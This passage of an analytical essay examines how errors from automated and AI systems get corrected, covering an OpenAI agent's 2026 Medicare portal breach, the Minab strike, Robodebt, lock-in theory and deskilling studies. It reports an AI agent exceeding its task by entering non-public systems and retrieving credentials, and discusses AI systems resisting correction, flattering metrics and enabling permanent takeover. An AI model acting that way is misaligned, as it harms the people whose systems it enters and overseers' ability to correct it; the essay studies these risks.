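During internal training in June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model the harmless task of finding out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, according to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

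Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date, 18 June, which fits if he was using universal time.) OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. It found the breach only because another breach in July, at the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, had led it to look back through billions of training and evaluation runs.

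OpenAI then took 29 more days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. Another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days and the government for 9.

The first report also left things out. It called the problem a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which suited attacks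 by malicious people. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond one faulty website.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to Australian lawmakers in October that it had botched its handling of the incident. The known harm was small, but the weakness remained open for about twelve weeks, and for the last month OpenAI knew about it but Services Australia didn't. Services Australia had not delegated anything to the agent, had no reason to watch for it, and had no way to learn from OpenAI's logs.

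### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helps analysts find and select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though teams could have examined different targets at the same time.

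Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline overstates this, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and Newsweek reported that people ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

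These accounts could all be partly right. A database that wrongly listed a school as a military site would mislead people using paper maps as well as people using Maven. If the reports are accurate, AI probably contributed by reducing the time analysts spent on checks that might have exposed the error. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if so, that person could still have relied on outdated information.

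The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress were demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published any by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that US officials knew within hours that their military was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and Iran was a party to the war, so the claim needs confirmation from another source. If it is true, the people in command learned of the result almost at once and could use it to prevent a similar strike, but outsiders have little way to tell whether they did until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

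### Who forced the corrections?

| Case | Error began | People in a position to act knew | Error stopped | Time from start to stop | What forced the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 | Legal warning in November 2014; heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 | November 2019 | 4 years 7 months | Victims' lawsuits |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 or earlier | Internal legal memo in March 2017 | October 2019, when the court changed its position | At least 5 years | Parents and their lawyer, journalists, members of parliament |
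| Flash crash | 2:32 p.m., 6 May 2010 | Traders saw prices as they fell | About 3:00 p.m. the same day | 28 minutes | An automatic pause, then buyers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia on 11 September | Repairs under way by 14 September | About 12 weeks | OpenAI's own review |
| Minab | 28 February 2026 | Reportedly within hours | Too late to stop | None | No public correction by 26 November |

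Insiders ended the flash crash and the Medicare breach. The exchange had good reason to want orderly prices, and OpenAI had already suffered one embarrassing breach when it looked for others. In the two welfare scandals, insiders also saw the problem, but acting on it would have meant giving up promised savings and admitting that the state had broken the law. Robodebt continued for five years after the first legal warning. In the Dutch case, 31 months passed between Palmen's memo and the court's change of position.

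Feedback distance explains only part of these delays. It helps explain how one Australian department could hold legal advice that another apparently never saw, and how hundreds of tribunal decisions could be made without producing a judgment on the scheme as a whole. It does little to explain why ministers who could read about Robodebt in the newspapers in January 2017 kept it going for almost three more years. They had the information and authority to stop it but lacked the will. According to PM&C's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the government that later replaced them, they repeatedly dismissed concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts.

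Outsiders succeeded when they turned individual complaints into a broader challenge that officials couldn't settle case by case. Amato's lawyers did this by refusing to let the case end with her refund. The Dutch journalists did it by connecting families who had each believed they were alone. Both efforts depended on victims who knew who had harmed them, and on lawyers, reporters and legislators who were independent of the agency they were investigating. But independence didn't guarantee good judgment, since the Council of State supported the all-or-nothing rule for a long time.

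### Did longer delays do more harm?

In the welfare scandals, delays in correcting the mistake almost certainly increased the harm, because the same mistake kept affecting new people. If Robodebt had issued its unlawful debts at an even rate from July 2015 to November 2019, about two thirds of them, worth some A$1.1 billion, would have come after the end of 2016, when the scheme was already being heavily criticised. The true share was probably higher, because the scheme had begun operating at full scale only a few months before then.

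The other cases don't fit this pattern. The Medicare breach went unreported for almost three months but caused little damage that is known. The Minab strike did its damage in moments, and no report afterward could have reduced it. For an action like that, the delay that matters is the time between the last check of what was in the building and the decision to strike. Five cases this different can't establish a statistical relationship between delay and harm.

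These cases do fit the narrower claim that distance delays correction. Recovery was fastest where the people who saw the error could act on it themselves, and slowest where they had to persuade someone else. But a stock exchange differs from a welfare agency in many other ways. For example, nobody at the exchange would have lost face by letting prices recover. The two slowest cases also happened without advanced AI, in organisations with many human staff.

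Correction came in four of the five cases, even after years of resistance, and automation sometimes helped. OpenAI could find a single breach among billions of runs because it had recorded what its agents did, which would have been impossible with a similar number of unrecorded human actions. Automation also helped the Australian government identify hundreds of thousands of people to repay.

### The failures nobody has found

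These cases don't show how often errors are corrected, because people can study a failure only after someone discovers it. Suppose ten automated systems began making a serious error six years ago. Five of the errors were discovered, after one, two, three, four and five years, and the other five remain undetected. A researcher who studied only the known cases would find an average delay of three years and conclude that every error is eventually discovered. The average for all ten is already at least four and a half years, and it will keep rising while any of the errors remain undetected.

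Small mistakes that someone fixes the same day are also missing, because they don't lead to public inquiries. The best-known cases were therefore bad enough to prompt an inquiry and visible enough for one to begin. Robodebt was visible because it sent its victims letters demanding money. If a system had instead failed to offer people something they were entitled to, they might not have noticed, and perhaps no one would have sued.

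The Medicare case shows how easily a failure can stay hidden. Services Australia began investigating its own breach only after staff read OpenAI's email. If agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face the month after the breach, OpenAI might not have searched its old records, and the agency might still not know. The search also found that OpenAI's agents had been active in ways that involved three other Australian public bodies, though some of that activity was limited to data that was apparently already public.

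## What would make a loss of control irreversible?

The Australian government could refund the Robodebt money, but the harm was irreversible for the people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices and for their families. Anyone who claims that people could irreversibly lose control of AI-driven outcomes should therefore specify who would be unable to recover, over what period, and what recovery would require.

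### Who, how long and how much

A loss of control can be permanent for many citizens even if their country later recovers. If people lost control of their institutions in 2040 and their grandchildren regained it in 2110, most adults of 2040 would have died before then.

Researchers have very different periods in mind. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview on LessWrong by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, uses the term for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, are especially concerned with values that stay fixed for at least millions of years. To see how much these periods differ, suppose that people have the same small chance of regaining control every year. For a loss of control to have even odds of lasting, that chance can be no higher than this:

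| Period | Highest annual chance of return |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 in 44 |
| 100 years | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,440 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million |

A strong lobby and a tired electorate might keep the chance below 1 in 145 for a while. Keeping it below 1 in 1.4 million would require something that blocks almost every kind of change.

A loss of control is *strictly irreversible* if the people affected have no realistic way to undo it, whatever they are willing to spend or give up. Human extinction is the clearest case. A loss is *practically irreversible* if it could be undone, but doing so would be too expensive or slow for anyone to attempt. For example, a government could in principle hire and train 50,000 caseworkers to replace its AI agents, but a finance minister might never agree to pay for them.

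People may also be able to reverse a loss of control only partly. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers who clear an ancient forest. A new forest may later grow there and look much the same, but its ecology will be different.

### Why long dependence is not enough

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and limited interruptions of control don't meet these conditions.

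People can depend on a technology and still have a lot of control over it, as they do with electricity. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) asks what would happen if a study found that using electricity would make the long-term future worse. People would probably try to modify the network and refute the study, because giving up electricity would badly destabilise society. Yet governments have nationalised power companies, privatised them, capped their prices and closed their coal plants while maintaining the power supply. A society could likewise depend on AI for centuries and still be able to change what the AI does and who controls it.

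A long failure to recover doesn't prove permanence either. By 1980, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had spent most of four decades under Soviet rule, and many observers expected it to continue indefinitely. All three were independent by the end of 1991. If people have a 3% chance each year of regaining control, they have more than a one-in-five chance of failing for fifty years in a row. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who claims a loss is irreversible needs to explain why the ways of regaining control would remain unavailable. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough, since it may only reflect the forecaster's ignorance.

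### When going back costs more than switching did

Undoing a change often takes a bigger push than making it did, which is called hysteresis. Suppose an office pays people 100 to handle each case. Buying AI software and transferring the files would add 10 per case, so the office switches once AI costs less than 90. It then lets its staff go. Hiring and training new people would add 40 per case, so the office will return to people only if AI costs more than 140.

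If the cost of AI later rises to 120, this office will keep using it, while an identical office that never switched will keep its people and pay 100. Each is choosing its cheapest option, and only their histories differ. The vendor can raise its price to 139 without losing the first office. To bring people back when AI costs 120, someone would have to give the office a grant of more than 20 per case.

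Like the pension firm that skips its check, the office ignores costs that fall on other people. Suppose the AI costs the office 80 per case, but wrongly refused applicants lose another 70 per case on average. The total of 150 would justify a return, but the office pays only 80 and has no reason to consider it. Greater feedback distance can therefore keep an organisation from returning even when the return would be worth its full cost.

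Real companies show similar inertia. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that firms often stay in business for long periods while losing money. He argued that much of this inertia is sensible when the future is uncertain, because waiting helps firms learn whether the losses will last. An office paying 150 for AI might reasonably hold off on rehiring if it expected the price to fall again. Uncertainty widens the gap between the price at which people leave and the price at which they come back. An organisation's failure to return therefore doesn't show that somebody has trapped or deceived it.

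### What a way back is worth

An office can account for hysteresis before it delegates. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examined how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to delegate.

Suppose an office would gain 10 this year by delegating a task to AI. Next year, delegating would bring either another gain of 10 or a loss of 30, with equal chances, and the office will learn which before the year begins.

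| Choice | Total if next year is good | Total if next year is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate irrevocably | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Delegate now, stop if necessary | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Being able to stop raises the value of delegating by 15. Since the office could get 5 by waiting instead, it should pay at most 10 to keep that ability, for instance by retaining a few trained staff.

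Stopping usually causes some loss too. If the office would lose 20 by stopping in the bad case, reversible delegation is worth only 5 on average, the same as waiting. If it would lose 30, it gains nothing by stopping, so being able to reverse the decision adds no value. A practically irreversible decision can therefore be as bad for the person making it as a strictly irreversible one.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in general form. Let B be next year's benefit from delegation. An office that will know B before it decides can expect E[max(B, 0)], because it will delegate only if B is positive. An office that must decide without knowing B can expect only max(E[B], 0). In the example, the first is 5 and the second is 0, because B averages −10. Economists call the difference *quasi-option value*. It is never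 negative, since free information can't hurt an office that can ignore it.

Waiting has quasi-option value only if it lets an office learn something in time. If wrongful refusals take five years to discover, an office gains little by waiting one year. An office might also be able to learn how well delegation works only by trying it, in which case waiting is useless and a reversible trial is the better choice.

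Waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where a delay can prevent wasted spending but allows more warming. Similarly, a hospital that waits for better evidence about an AI system for detecting cancer may lose patients whom the system would have saved. The value of keeping options open can also be small. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this consideration mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

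An AI system designed to maximise expected value will undervalue waiting if its designers leave out what it could learn and do later. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) argues that systems designed to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. But the calculations above also maximise expected value, so the fault lies in what the designers leave out.

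### From delay to lock-in

Christiano's scenario, in which institutions pursue measurable goals at the expense of what people care about, doesn't explain in much detail why people couldn't eventually change course. Clarke tried to supply the missing step with five mechanisms:

- Competition rewards whatever pays in the short term.
- People who profit from the AI systems lobby against limits on them.
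- Good figures leave honest observers unsure whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist attempts to take back influence.

Clarke thinks dependence and resistance could make the loss permanent, while the other mechanisms mostly delay a correction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments that he also expected lock-in mainly for those two reasons. Clarke supports the mechanisms with historical cases but considers these cases far from decisive evidence.

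In one of these cases, competition, lobbying and doubts about the science slowed action on climate change, and physical processes then made some of the damage permanent. No physical process would make a society's loss of influence permanent in this way, so a social or technical process would have to keep people from regaining it. The possible processes differ greatly in how long they could last.

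### Rivals that won't go back

Suppose two neighbouring countries have handed their air defences over to AI systems that neither fully understands. Each rates its security at 4 out of 10, and each would rise to 6 if both put human officers back in charge. But if only one did so, it would fall to 1 and its rival would rise to 8, because the rival could react faster. Each country therefore keeps its AI system and stays at 4. Even if they agreed to switch back together, each would be tempted to cheat, so they would need a way to check on each other.

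The adoption of farming may have created a similar trap. Clarke cites evidence that early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Farming communities could support more people, and their larger numbers helped them displace communities that didn't farm. After several generations, the farming communities had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering.

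Japan's history with guns is a test of whether rivalry is what keeps a society in such a trap. Finnveden and colleagues, citing Jared Diamond, write that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated from other countries. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave the government a strong reason to rearm. The historian David Howell has shown that Japanese villagers kept many guns for hunting and scaring off animals, so the country gave up less than Diamond's account suggests. Still, its rulers could neglect military firearms for two centuries because they faced little threat from abroad.

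A competitive trap lasts only as long as the rivalry, which can end if the rivals reach an enforceable agreement or unite, or if one defeats the others. The trap is therefore a case of practical irreversibility. But a victory by one side could leave everyone else with even less influence.

### People without leverage

Clarke regards the colonisation of New Zealand as a fairly close parallel to Christiano's scenario. In 1769, only Māori lived there. British traders offered them metal tools and guns, and each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, fought between Māori tribes. The Māori were better off economically at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, buyers acquired over 30% of New Zealand for the equivalent of about NZ$225,000 today. Once the settlers were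 strong enough, they broke agreements, fought wars and confiscated land under an 1863 law.

After decades of protest and legal action, the Māori regained part of the influence that Clarke describes as permanently lost. In 1975, New Zealand set up a tribunal to hear claims that the government had broken the treaty. In 1995, 132 years after the confiscation law, the government apologised to the Waikato-Tainui tribes and agreed to a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what they had lost. The loss was partly reversible for the tribes, although the people who had lost their land died long before the settlement.

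The Māori achieved this with little of their former economic and military leverage, partly through courts and a parliament that could recognise an old wrong. Citizens of oil states, by contrast, regained some influence when their rulers' oil income fell. The Māori case suggests that even rulers who never again needed the rest of the population might be persuaded to restore its influence. The loss would be permanent only if those rulers and all their successors refused.

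### Systems that learn from their own effects

A return can also fail because an AI system has changed the conditions that people want to return to. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) describes a city whose traffic controller adjusts the signals and learns from the resulting traffic. Basir models it as a Petri net, a diagram in which events add or remove tokens. The tokens represent quantities such as queues of cars, officials' reliance on the controller, and the share of traffic data that the controller has influenced. As officials come to trust the controller, they supervise it less, and engineers retrain it on traffic it helped create.

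Suppose two roads into a city each carry 500 cars an hour (the numbers are invented). After a busy month on the north road, the controller gives that road longer green lights. Drivers notice, and 100 an hour switch to the north road. The next round of training data therefore has 600 cars an hour on the north road and 400 on the south road, so the controller makes the north road's green lights longer still. Eventually 800 cars an hour use the north road.

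If the city then switches the controller off and restores the old signal timings, 800 cars will meet lights set for 500. The resulting traffic jams could mislead officials into thinking they can't manage without the controller, even though it caused the imbalance.

Basir calls this practical irreversibility and argues that undoing it would require outside intervention, such as resetting policies, recalibrating sensors or overriding the controller. A city council could do all of these, and most drivers would probably adjust within weeks. The model is also conceptual and uses no measurements from a real city. Something similar happened without AI in the twentieth century, when new roads attracted more drivers and planners used the higher traffic counts to justify building more roads. Some cities later reversed course, including Seoul, which began demolishing an elevated motorway through its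 centre in 2003 and restored the stream beneath it.

Loss of control is harder to undo when a system determines what people can know. Basir's other main example is a public agency that retrains its risk scores on the results of investigations those scores prompted, much as the benefits office's fraud score could be trained on its own refusals. After ten years, the agency may have no recent records of what it would have found without the scores. It could rebuild that knowledge by investigating a random sample of cases, but someone would first have to doubt the scores enough to pay for the investigations.

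Basir also argues that if a system can reach an unacceptable state at all, neither better objectives nor later governance can guarantee that it never will. This conclusion is weak, because a system without a guarantee of safety can still be very unlikely to fail. By the same reasoning, a society that always kept some minimum chance of returning from such a state would eventually return.

### People who no longer want to return

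People may have the legal right to change course and never use it. Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the definition. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead say that something becomes locked in when many long-term outcomes were possible beforehand and far fewer have a realistic chance afterwards. Their definition covers a society that could change but predictably won't. They acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to new arguments.

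A woman who has never met a caseworker may prefer the AI agents that handle her housing claim, and she may be right. Her preference is more worrying if the agents have hidden their mistakes from her, or if she cannot find out how the alternatives would work.

Clarke describes two ways AI systems could produce the worrying kind of contentment. They could improve the figures people use to judge them, so that nobody sees a reason for change, and they could influence what people want, for instance through highly persuasive media. How far they went would depend on their abilities. A police system designed only to minimise complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could plan further ahead and divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives.

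A society takes a long time to forget how things used to be. In the fourteenth century BC, the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten and tried to erase some of their names. After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion. He had reigned for only about 17 years, so most older adults could remember life before him. Sixty years after a country automated its public offices, few people who had ever run them would be left, since even someone who was 25 at the time would be 85. Written records and contact with countries that had kept human officials would preserve some of that knowledge. If persuasive AI could change people's preferences directly, the loss might not take generations, but there is little evidence so far that AI can do this reliably to a whole population.

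### Institutions that enforce their own rules

The most durable form of lock-in would be an institution that could preserve its own goals and defeat anyone who tried to change them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They suggest that less capable AI might be enough, but they assume AGI in their argument.

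Past governments failed to last for several reasons. Other countries invaded them, leaders died and their successors had different ideas, new technologies favoured new values, and people rebelled. Nazi Germany, sometimes called the "Thousand-Year Reich" by the Nazis, lasted twelve years. Removing only one of these causes might not help much. Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. To last, an institution would have to deal with all of these causes together.

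AGI could give an institution three ways to keep pursuing the same goals. First, the institution could store its goals as digital files or entire AI minds, with many copies and error correction so that the information never degraded. Second, it could have AI systems carry out those goals, rather than rely on human officials who might have doubts. For difficult decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it the relevant information and ask for its judgment. Third, if the institution already had unchallenged economic and military power, it could produce enough loyal AI systems to watch for potential rivals and stop them early.

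It could also guard against random changes in individual AI systems by having many of them vote. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each of 11 systems has drifted from the original goals. If these chances are independent, a majority will have drifted in only about one in 3,400 cases. But voting won't help against a flaw that all 11 share, and copies of one system are likely to share flaws. An especially cautious institution could respond by forbidding whole areas of philosophy or halting technological progress, to keep its systems from encountering arguments or situations that might change them.

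Finnveden and colleagues are confident that AGI could preserve information and that a dominant institution could prevent disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would faithfully pursue the intended goals and keep doing so. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. If developers kept building more powerful systems without ever learning to control their goals, people might permanently lose power to those systems instead.

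They argue mainly that such an institution is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. Their claim that it could last millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and let it defend itself. These powers might never agree, but they could have understandable reasons to, such as permanently banning weapons that could destroy civilisation or protecting basic rights. The institution could also allow change through democratic votes, in which case it would be very stable without taking control away from people.

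### What today's AI could already lock in

| What prevents a return | AI required | Closest historical parallel | What could still allow a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals that won't go back | Today's AI is enough in some industries | Farming, muskets in New Zealand | An enforceable agreement or the end of the rivalry |
| Lack of leverage | AI that can replace most workers, officials and soldiers | Māori land loss, oil states | A new need for people, or leaders open to persuasion |
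| Systems that retrain on their own effects | Today's AI | Roads built for traffic that earlier roads attracted | An outside reset |
| No wish to return | Today's AI for flattering figures, much stronger AI for reliable persuasion | Farming | Records, memories and contact with other societies |
| Institutions that enforce their own rules | AI far beyond today's, including control of factories and weapons | None that lasted | Very little, if one institution controls the world |

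The routes that need only today's AI lead to practical irreversibility, and people have escaped such situations before, sometimes after a century or more. Only one route on the list could plausibly lead to a loss of control that lasts a million years. That route has no real precedent and depends on AI that doesn't yet exist.

The weaker routes could still lead to the strongest one. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution wouldn't need to be perfectly stable from the start, because a dominant government with enough control to last a few decades could use that time to develop the technology to last for centuries. Competition or a lack of leverage might similarly keep people from regaining control until the loss had become much harder to reverse.

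Suppose AI capable of running such an institution arrives twenty years after people lose control. If they have a 3% chance each year of regaining control, there is a 54% chance that they won't have regained it by the time this AI arrives. If their annual chance is 10%, this falls to 12%.

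## Can people win back skills they have stopped using?

A government that wanted to take a task back from AI would need people who could still do it or could learn in time. Deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, could leave it without such people even if it still had the right to change course. Researchers have begun to measure how much skill people lose when they work with AI. They know much less about how quickly people regain it, which matters more for whether a loss of control could be permanent.

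### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

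These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so a drop of 6 percentage points within months would be alarming if AI caused it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The centres then did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before, on patients who may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had once found without it, though that difference could be due to chance. They may have paid less attention when using AI, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

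The Polish study ended while the doctors were still using AI on other days, so it couldn't show whether the effect would last. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. This table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

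| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The study was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%. It also did not include the smallest polyps. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost some vigilance, which people can probably recover faster than knowledge.

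The evidence from medicine is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### What pilots forget first

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. Only two ever practised with all the main automatic systems off, yet most of the 16 could still read the instruments and control the plane by hand.

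They had more trouble with the thinking that a flight computer normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. When they navigated without the computer, they strayed from their assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. A 1971 experiment had found a similar pattern in pilots who didn't fly at all for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures.

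Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so we can't tell how much skill they had lost. But the result raises a concern about plans that keep people in charge as supervisors, because supervisors depend mainly on the kind of skill that seems to fade first. More hopefully, the pilots' performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered while the automation was on, so people who follow a machine's work closely may keep more of their judgment than people who pay little attention to it.

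### Students who never learned

Some people will start using AI before they have any skill to lose. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with almost a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four maths sessions, the students heard a lesson, practised on problems and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others used GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, a version that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the figures behind this table:

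| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | about 65% | 32% |

Students who used GPT Base did much better in practice sessions than those who used only books, but then scored 17% lower in the exam. They most often asked it, "What is the answer?" They didn't think they had learned less, and a teacher who saw only their practice scores would have thought they were doing well.

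These students took the exam straight after the practice, so they had failed to learn the skill rather than forgotten it. That is harder to put right, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time. GPT Tutor shows that the harm depends on how the AI works, though it didn't improve exam scores either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved trainee doctors' later work, but it included only six trainees.

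### A model in which skill collapses

None of these studies followed people for long enough to show whether a loss could become permanent. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to answer that question with a mathematical model, and concluded that it could. Their model tracks human skill H and the share of tasks that people delegate D, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes according to

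dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, and α is its speed. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn slowly when they know very little or have almost mastered the skill. The small number ε, which the model sets at 0.01, lets people with no skill at all begin to learn, for instance from books. The second part is forgetting, which has speed β and increases with delegation. Delegation changes according to

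dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is AI's ability compared with a human expert's. The parameter γ sets how much more people delegate when AI is better than they are, and δ sets how much they copy one another. D̄ is the average level of delegation.

As long as K is below 1, these equations have two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing. In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything. A society between the two will drift towards one or the other, depending on where it starts.

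Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who began with about 80% of full skill and delegated about 10% of their tasks. When K was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90, and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. They call the point where skill falls most steeply, near K = 0.85, a critical threshold.

A table in the paper lists GPT-4 as just past the threshold in March 2023, with a K of 0.86. K in that table is an average of scores on exams and other tests, divided by the scores of human experts, and a program can pass a medical licensing exam without being able to run a clinic. The threshold also depends on where people start, not only on AI. In the equations, full skill stays stable until K reaches 1. Society tips earlier in the simulation because random variation pushes people over the dividing line.

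The model's link to real data is weak too. Park and colleagues fitted a separate forgetting rate to each of four results, including those from Poland and Turkey, and with that freedom the model could have matched any four results. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. That figure came from *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), a study of what pilots think about during automated flight. Their largest test used maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but they measured delegation by internet adoption, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of decline but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

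The paper also claims that a modest amount of compulsory practice would preserve most human skill, but in its simulation with K at 0.90, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill only from 0.159 to 0.305. That is 92% more than without the rule, but less than a third of full skill and well under half of the simulated people's starting skill. Even with 40% practice, final skill was 0.528.

### How long recovery takes in the model

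Park and colleagues say a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They estimate the recovery time as about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 units of time with their standard values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

This estimate takes the speed at which people learn when they know nothing and assumes that it never increases. In the model's own first equation, it does increase, because each bit of skill makes the next bit easier to learn. If people stop delegating (D = 0), the time they need to go from skill H₀ to skill H is

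t = ln[(H + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((1 − H)(H₀ + ε))] / (α(1 + ε))

Going from no skill to half of full skill takes roughly ln(1/ε)/α, or 4.6/α, which is about 92 units instead of 2,000. A simulation elsewhere in the paper gives 77.8 units, close to the formula's result for people who start with 1% of full skill.

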